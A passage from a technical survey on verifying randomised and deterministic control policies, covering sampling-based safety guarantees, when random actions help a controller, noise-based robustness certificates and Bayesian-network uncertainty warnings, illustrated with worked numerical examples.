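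*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers a rigorous way to compare two policies and stop testing early. It uses sequential statistical tests, because stopping an ordinary test when the result looks good makes a false positive more likely.

Some evaluations test only a deterministic version of the random policy. The main results in *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) come from policies that always choose the most likely action, and the random seeds change only the environment's starting state. The results are valid for that deterministic controller but not for one that samples its actions.

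Keeping the noise fixed can greatly change a policy's success rate. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) replace the noise vector that a policy normally redraws with a constant one. On a real robot arm, the original policy picked up a block in 80% of runs. With one constant vector it succeeded in 49 of 50 new runs, and with another in 2 of 50. In 46 of 51 tasks, they found a constant vector that beat the original policy.

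Patil and colleagues used one set of runs to search for good vectors and another to measure success. If they had used the same runs for both, the best vector's score would have been partly due to luck.

### Probabilistic against sure guarantees

Lechner and colleagues object to sampling because a 99.9% guarantee is too weak for a large fleet and because a simulated run covers only a finite time.

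The first objection applies to every probabilistic guarantee, including a proved bound of 99.9%. Sampling can go beyond 99.9%, since three million runs without a failure support a failure rate below one in a million. The limit is the amount of computation. Suppose a million cars each make 1,000 trips a year and the manufacturer will accept one failure a year across the fleet. Showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion runs without a failure. At one minute of computing per run, 10,000 processors would need about seven months, and they would have to start again after every change to the controller.

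The second objection is correct for simulation alone, but a certificate can cover the time after the simulation ends. If V is a supermartingale certificate that never rises on average, then

Pr[ever unsafe] ≤ Pr[unsafe within N steps] + E[V(x_N)]

where the last term counts only runs that are still safe at step N. In the noise-free toy loop that starts at 0.2 and redraws its gain at every step, V = x² makes the last term at most 0.0000054 after ten steps. Ten-step simulations are then enough for a statement about all time. An engineer needs a certificate for this, however, which is exactly what is missing for a camera-driven car. In systems with Gaussian noise of constant size, safety for all time is impossible anyway, so a finite horizon is the only useful choice.

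The argument for sampling is that it works on systems the proofs can't handle. The proofs of sure safety by Lechner and colleagues cover only small networks with truncated weights, and none of the methods described so far has produced a proof for a closed loop with camera images as input. With sampling, a larger network makes each simulated run slower but doesn't increase the number of runs needed. A failed run also gives engineers a counterexample to study.

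For a small controller with a good model, a proof of sure safety is a stronger result than a statistical guarantee, but a statistical guarantee is the only kind realistically available for a large controller.

### Repeated seeds and missing starting states

The formulas assume that every run is an independent draw of everything that varies, and test code can easily violate this. If a program resets the random seed before each run of the toy loop, and the controller draws its gain once per run, all 30,000 runs use the same gain. With probability 0.894 that gain is good and the tester sees no failures, although 10.6% of deployed runs would fail. For a diffusion policy, resetting the seed repeats a sequence of noise vectors instead of a single vector. The distortion is therefore probably smaller than in the experiments of Patil and colleagues, but the runs are still not independent.

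Reusing a few draws causes a milder form of the same error. Suppose 1% of weight draws make the car on the narrow bridge swerve over the edge. If a tester draws 100 networks and simulates each one 300 times, there is a 37% chance that none of the 30,000 runs includes a swerve, because all 100 networks are good. For failures caused by the weights, the sample size is 100. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the same point about robots that handle unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters more than the number of trials.

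Statistical guarantees also depend on the starting states. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) computes confidence intervals for a policy's average performance over a distribution of environments, and most statistical tests estimate an average too. These results apply only if the machine meets the same distribution in use. In the noise-free toy loop with a new gain at every step, fewer than three in a million runs starting from 0.2 fail. About 6.3% of runs starting from 0.9 fail at the first step, which no number of runs from 0.2 would reveal.

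Sampling starting states from the whole region where the controller may be switched on helps, but the runs can still miss small dangerous areas. If one starting state in a million leads to certain failure, 30,000 runs have a 97% chance of missing all such states. A proof that covers every starting state has to account for these states.

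## Whether randomness makes a controller safer

Random actions make a controller harder to verify, so an engineer needs a reason to keep them. Safety is not a reason if the controller observes the full state and aims only to maximise a reach-avoid probability, because for every random policy, some deterministic policy succeeds at least as often. This result depends on several conditions, and randomness can help a great deal when one of them fails.

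### Why some deterministic policy is at least as good

Let Q_k(x, a) be the probability of success if the controller takes action a in state x at step k and follows its random policy π from then on. The policy's own probability of success is an average of these values, and an average never exceeds its largest term:

V_k(x) = Σ_a π(a | x) · Q_k(x, a) ≤ max_a Q_k(x, a)

Suppose three actions lead to success with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and a random policy picks them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The policy succeeds with probability 0.77, while always taking the first action would succeed with probability 0.9.

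To cover a whole run, we work backwards from the last decision before the deadline. There, we replace the random choice in each state with the action that has the highest Q. This can't lower the probability of success from any state, so it can't lower the values one step earlier either. We then make the same replacement at that earlier step, and so on back to the start. The resulting deterministic policy does at least as well as the random one from every starting state.

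With continuous commands there may be no best action. For example, if the available commands are the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and command u succeeds with probability u, then a slightly larger command is always better. The argument still works, because some command always does at least as well as the average. When there are infinitely many states, the function that assigns an action to each state must also be regular enough for the probabilities of runs to exist. Bertsekas and Shreve's *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming* explains which functions qualify and shows that remembering earlier states doesn't improve the best achievable result.

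Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, apply this theory to the probability of staying in a safe set. They prove that taking the best action at each step of the backward recursion gives the highest achievable probability, and that a policy achieving it exists if the controller has finitely many actions. They consider only deterministic policies, so the comparison with random policies comes from the averaging argument. *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2010) treats the reach-avoid version of the problem.

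### Controllers without a clock

The best policy for a task with a deadline is a sequence of rules, one for each step, as in *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (2014). The controller may therefore need the remaining time as an input.

A hypothetical robot has two steps in which to reach its goal. A careful move succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A bold move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise destroys the robot.

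| Policy | Success within two steps |
|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.75 |
| Always bold | 0.80 |
| Bold with probability 2/3 at each step | 0.817 |
| Careful first, then bold | 0.90 |

A controller whose inputs don't include the time does slightly better by acting at random, but adding the time as an input helps much more. The cart-pole controller, for example, has four inputs, and none of them is the time.

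When a task has no deadline, a deterministic policy can choose an action with the highest Q in every state and still fail. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to stand still or step into the goal. It eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, so both actions have a Q of 1. A policy of always standing still therefore meets the highest-Q condition, but the robot never arrives. A deterministic policy can succeed here, but it has to choose an action that makes progress. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010), in *Randomness for Free*, note that, by an earlier theorem of Martin, deterministic strategies are as powerful as random ones, even over unlimited time, if the state is fully visible and there is no opponent.

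### Places that look the same to the sensors

A robot starts at one end of a three-cell corridor and must reach the middle cell. Its sensors report a wall ahead and a wall behind at both ends, so it can't tell which end it is at. If it always moves right, it succeeds from the left end but bumps into the wall forever at the right end. If both starting ends are equally likely, every deterministic policy without memory succeeds half the time.

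If the robot tosses a coin at every step to choose its direction, each choice is correct with probability 0.5, so it reaches the goal within ten steps with probability 0.999. A deterministic robot with one bit of memory does better, because it can try right, then left, and arrive within two steps. Chatterjee and colleagues prove more generally that, for a single controller with incomplete observations, deterministic strategies that can use the history of observations do as well as random ones.

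How much the coin helps depends on how likely a wrong move is to destroy the robot. If every bump destroys it, flipping the coin gives a success probability of 0.5, no better than always moving right. If a bump destroys it one time in ten, the coin gives 0.5/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.91, and the robot with memory gets 0.95.

How often a BNN redraws its weights also matters. A BNN without memory that draws its weights once per run is a deterministic network for that run, so it can get stuck in the corridor like any other, and it can get out only if it draws new weights during the run.

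### Opponents who can predict the controller

Suppose a robot must leave a building through one of two doors while a pursuer guards one of them, and both choose at the same moment. If the robot's policy is deterministic, a pursuer who knows it always guards the door the robot chooses. If the robot instead picks a door by tossing a fair coin, it escapes with probability 0.5, even if the pursuer knows the policy.

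The coin helps the robot only if neither side sees the other's choice of door before making its own. A pursuer that sees the robot commit first can choose the same door, and if the robot sees the pursuer commit first, it can escape every time without a coin. Chatterjee and colleagues show that random strategies are no stronger than deterministic ones when both sides see the whole state and take turns. Random strategies can be stronger when both sides move at once, or when there is an opponent and at least one side has incomplete information.

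Memory doesn't always remove the need for randomness when the controller faces an opponent. In one example, the controller can't distinguish two states that call for different actions, while the opponent sees everything. No deterministic strategy guarantees a win, even with a full record of past observations. If the controller instead chooses between the two actions with equal probability, it has a 1/2 chance of winning in each round and eventually wins with probability 1.

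A robot that meets the same pursuer repeatedly also needs a new random draw for each encounter. If it keeps one draw for the whole run, the pursuer can learn how it behaves from the first encounter.

Verifiers sometimes model disturbances such as wind as an adversary trying to cause a failure. *A stochastic games framework for verification and control* computes the highest reach-avoid probability a controller can achieve against a rational adversary's worst behaviour. This is a cautious way to model wind, but a gust doesn't depend on what the controller is about to do, so randomness that helps only against the modelled adversary may bring no benefit in real wind.

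### Limits on average risk

Randomness can also help when the controller has a second aim. Suppose a delivery vehicle can choose between a direct route, which takes 10 minutes and ends in a crash 2 times in 10,000, and a safe detour, which takes 20 minutes. Its owner accepts an average of 1 crash in 10,000 trips. A deterministic vehicle that makes the same choice every time has to take the detour. One that tosses a fair coin to choose its route before each trip averages 15 minutes and meets the limit exactly.

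*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) gives a similar example about a commuter during a train strike. No deterministic strategy both gets the commuter to work on time with probability above 90% and keeps the average journey below 27 time units. Choosing at random between "always take the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" meets both requirements.

Main and Randour prove that a controller needs very little randomness when it is judged on d measures of performance whose expected values are finite under every strategy. It can match the averages of any random strategy by picking at random, at the start, from at most d + 1 deterministic strategies and following its pick throughout. The deterministic strategies may need memory. Main and Randour also show that randomness is unnecessary when the aims have a strict order of priority. For example, if safety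 always comes first and speed only breaks ties, some deterministic strategy does at least as well as any random one.

Whether randomness helps a controller can depend on when the controller makes its random choice. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller can wait or attempt to reach a goal. In one version, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.08, fails permanently with probability 0.02 and otherwise changes nothing. The controller must keep its total probability of failure at or below 0.16.

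| Policy | Reaches goal | Fails | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attempt | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Attempt with the same positive probability at every step | 0.8 | 0.2 | no |
| Toss once: keep attempting with probability 0.8, otherwise never attempt | 0.64 | 0.16 | yes |
| Make up to 15 attempts, then stop | 0.635 | 0.159 | yes |

Tossing a coin at every step doesn't help here, because it slows the attempts down but, with unlimited time, the controller still makes enough of them to fail with probability 0.2. A single toss at the start solves the problem. Omidi and colleagues prove that its advantage in success probability over policies that use the same action probabilities at every visit to a state can come arbitrarily close to 1. If attempts go wrong 1% of the time instead of 20% and the limit on failure probability is 0.0099, one toss gives a success probability of 0.98, while the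 best policy with fixed action probabilities that stays within the limit never attempts anything.

The last row of the table shows that a deterministic controller with a counter does almost as well and spreads the risk more evenly across runs. Under the single toss, four runs in five have a failure probability of 0.2, which is above the limit, and the other runs bring the average down. With the counter, every run starts with a failure probability of 0.159. The difference may not matter to a fleet owner, but it might matter to a passenger who knows the result of the toss.

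Omidi and colleagues compute such policies with a linear program. It finds how often an optimal controller should end up in each state, then builds two policies and a rule for switching between them. In a six-state example, the controller had to be safe with probability at least 0.85. The safer policy reached the goal with probability 0.383 and was safe with probability 0.957. The riskier policy reached the goal with probability 0.591 but was safe with probability only 0.813. Starting with the riskier policy and switching to the safer one at a random moment reached the goal with probability 0.537 and was safe with probability exactly 0.85.

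### Using the environment's noise as a coin

Even a controller with several aims may not need its own source of randomness. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) proves this for systems in which no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after a transition. For every random policy in such a system, some deterministic policy matches it on every measure of performance. Gaussian environmental noise produces transitions of this kind. The theorem covers bounded, discounted rewards and a class of processes that end.

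For example, if the delivery vehicle's exact starting position varies from trip to trip, the vehicle can take the direct route when the position in millimetres is even and the detour when it is odd. This rule is deterministic, but the vehicle takes each route about half the time.

Such rules may be awkward for a neural controller, because the network would have to change its action over tiny distances and bound propagation would need equally tiny cells. Choosing the action by coin toss is easier to analyse. The theorem also assumes a fixed starting distribution, so a rule that splits trips evenly at one depot may not do so at another.

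### Exploration during training

A learning algorithm needs random actions for a different reason: it doesn't yet know which action is best. Suppose one route fails 1% of the time and another fails 10% of the time. A learner tries each route once and then always takes the one with the higher success rate so far. With probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, the better route fails on its only trial and the worse one succeeds. The learner then takes the worse route from then on, because that route's success rate stays above the better route's rate of zero. Occasional random choices would eventually correct the mistake.

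Exploring through random actions helps a controller only while it is learning. Once training stops, a deterministic controller can use everything learned from that exploration. A controller that keeps learning after deployment has to keep exploring, and the engineer needs some way to limit the damage, such as the truncated weights that Lechner and colleagues propose.

### Certificates that need added noise

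Randomness can also make a controller easier to certify against attacks on its sensors. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds new Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy uses it. If o_k is the observation at step k, the controller samples its action from

π(· | o_k + δ_k), with δ_k ~ N(0, σ²I)

The certificate is a lower bound on the expected total reward when an attacker alters the observations by a limited amount. If a run earns 1 for staying safe and 0 otherwise, the expected total reward is the probability of staying safe.

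The noise helps because it makes small alterations hard to distinguish from chance. Let p be the probability of safety without an attack. Let ε limit the attacker's total alteration, measured as the square root of the summed squares over all steps. A standard argument about Gaussian distributions gives

Pr[safe under attack] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

The worst case is a controller that fails exactly when the noise points far enough in the attacker's direction. For p = 0.99, the bound is 0.966 if ε is half of σ, 0.908 if they are equal, and 0.628 if ε is twice σ.

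Since ε covers the whole run, the guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. An attacker who shifts every reading by 0.01 reaches a total of 0.1 after 100 steps and 1.0 after 10,000 steps. The tester also has to estimate p from simulated runs, so there is some chance that the certificate is wrong.

For other rewards, the method applies the same kind of bound to the probability of exceeding each reward level, then adds up the results. Suppose a controller can score 0, 50 or 100 points, and it scores at least 50 with probability 0.99 and 100 with probability 0.9. Its mean score is 94.5. When ε = σ, an attack can reduce the two probabilities to no lower than 0.908 and 0.611, so the mean under attack is at least 75.9.

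More noise doesn't always give a better certificate, because it also makes the task harder. Suppose raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers p from 0.99 to 0.95. The bound then drops from 0.908 to 0.874 against an attack of size 0.1, but rises from 0.628 to 0.740 against an attack of size 0.2.

*CROP* (2021) bounds percentiles of the reward as well as its mean. Percentiles suit safety better because good runs can't make up for bad ones, as they can in a mean. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the lower bound on the mean directly by optimisation.

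None of these bounds shows that adding noise makes a controller safer. The same network without noise may be more or less robust. The bounds apply only to the noisy controller, so the certificate no longer applies if an engineer switches the noise off before deployment.

### Removing the randomness before deployment

When none of these exceptions applies, some deterministic controller is at least as safe as the trained random one, but the engineer still has to find it. The argument at the start of this section picks the action with the highest probability of success, which requires computing or estimating Q. Trained policies output action probabilities instead. Obvious shortcuts, such as always taking the action the policy is most likely to take, may not give a controller that is as safe, because that action is often good but not guaranteed to be.

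Taking the average action is another shortcut. It works well in the noisy toy loop, where the randomly drawn gain adds to the disturbance. Ignoring the rare failures, the state's long-run standard deviation is 0.130 with a new gain at every step, 0.115 with the mean gain of 1.0, and 0.100 with the best gain, 1.5.

Averaging safe actions can produce a dangerous one when they lie on both sides of it, as with a BNN that is equally split between steering left and right around an obstacle. Michelmore and colleagues point out that a controller makes this mistake if it picks the command with the smallest expected squared error, because that command is the mean, which points straight at the obstacle. If the two turns are −0.5 and +0.5, driving straight has an expected squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for either turn, even though it is the only one of the three commands that causes a crash.

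If the safe commands form a single interval, the average of safe commands is always safe. If an obstacle splits that interval in two, the average can fall in the gap and be unsafe.

Sampling a new command at every step doesn't solve this either. Suppose the car makes 20 decisions before it reaches the obstacle, each moving it 20 centimetres left or right, and must end up at least 1.5 metres from the centre to avoid a collision. If left and right stay equally likely, the moves mostly cancel out and the car hits the obstacle 88% of the time. In practice, more of the networks may favour left once the car has drifted left, which would help. A controller that draws one network and keeps it does commit to a side, but a deterministic rule that always passes on the left also does this.

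Michelmore and colleagues avoid averaging by dividing the steering range into intervals and choosing the most likely one. But when left and right are almost equally likely, small changes in the camera image could make the choice flip back and forth. Giving the controller some memory of its last decision would prevent this.

### Sampled and deterministic versions of the same policy

The most direct comparison comes from Gross and Spieker's analysis of three games. Removing the randomness eliminated collisions in Crazy Climber and did not change the results for Freeway and Avoidance. It also cut the Crazy Climber model to a fifth of its size and the running time to about a ninth.

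This is only weak evidence that deterministic versions are safer. The sampled Crazy Climber policy climbed about 76 levels per episode on average at the end of training, so its collisions may have been infrequent. Gross and Spieker don't report how far the deterministic policy climbs, so it might avoid falling objects through skill or because it hardly climbs at all. With only one trained policy per game, the results can't show how often removing randomness helps.

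A policy's performance after its randomness is removed can depend heavily on how it is removed. In robot-arm trials by Patil and colleagues, the policy succeeded almost every time with its noise fixed at one vector and failed almost every time with the noise fixed at another. Both fixed versions are deterministic, so testing the original random policy reveals little about either.

Fixing a single draw has a similar effect in a BNN controller. If a manufacturer draws one gain for the noise-free toy loop and installs it in every car without checking, there is a 10.6% chance that the whole fleet is defective. Drawing a separate gain for each car gives the same expected number of defective cars but makes it very unlikely that every car is defective. In either case, the manufacturer can avoid defective cars by checking that each gain lies between 0.5 and 2.5 before installing it.

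### Disagreement as a warning signal

A BNN can improve safety without acting at random, because disagreement among its networks can serve as a warning that the controller is in an unfamiliar or ambiguous situation. In the driving study, the car always took the most likely steering command, so the large rise in estimated safety came from these warnings and the responses to them, not from random steering.

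In the obstacle example, if half the networks steer left and half steer right, the decision confidence is 0.5 for either turn and 0 for driving straight. Both values are below the study's threshold of 0.6, so the car brakes, even if its controller makes the mistake of averaging the two turns and choosing to drive straight.

If 65% of the networks steer left, the car turns left, slows down and alerts the driver. At 75%, confidence is high enough not to trigger the slowdown or the alert, though the separate limit on mutual information may still make the car slow down. Higher thresholds would catch more dangerous situations but also interrupt the driver more often.

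Michelmore and colleagues chose their thresholds after seeing how uncertainty behaved in simulated approaches to the obstacle, so the improvement may be smaller for hazards that nobody has simulated. The uncertainty signal also fails if all the networks confidently make the same mistake, and it needs a safe response to trigger. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a different response from a car, which can brake before it reaches a stationary vehicle.

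An engineer can keep the warning and remove the remaining randomness by drawing a fixed list of networks before deployment. The car then computes the disagreement among those networks exactly, and the same camera image always produces the same command and warning.
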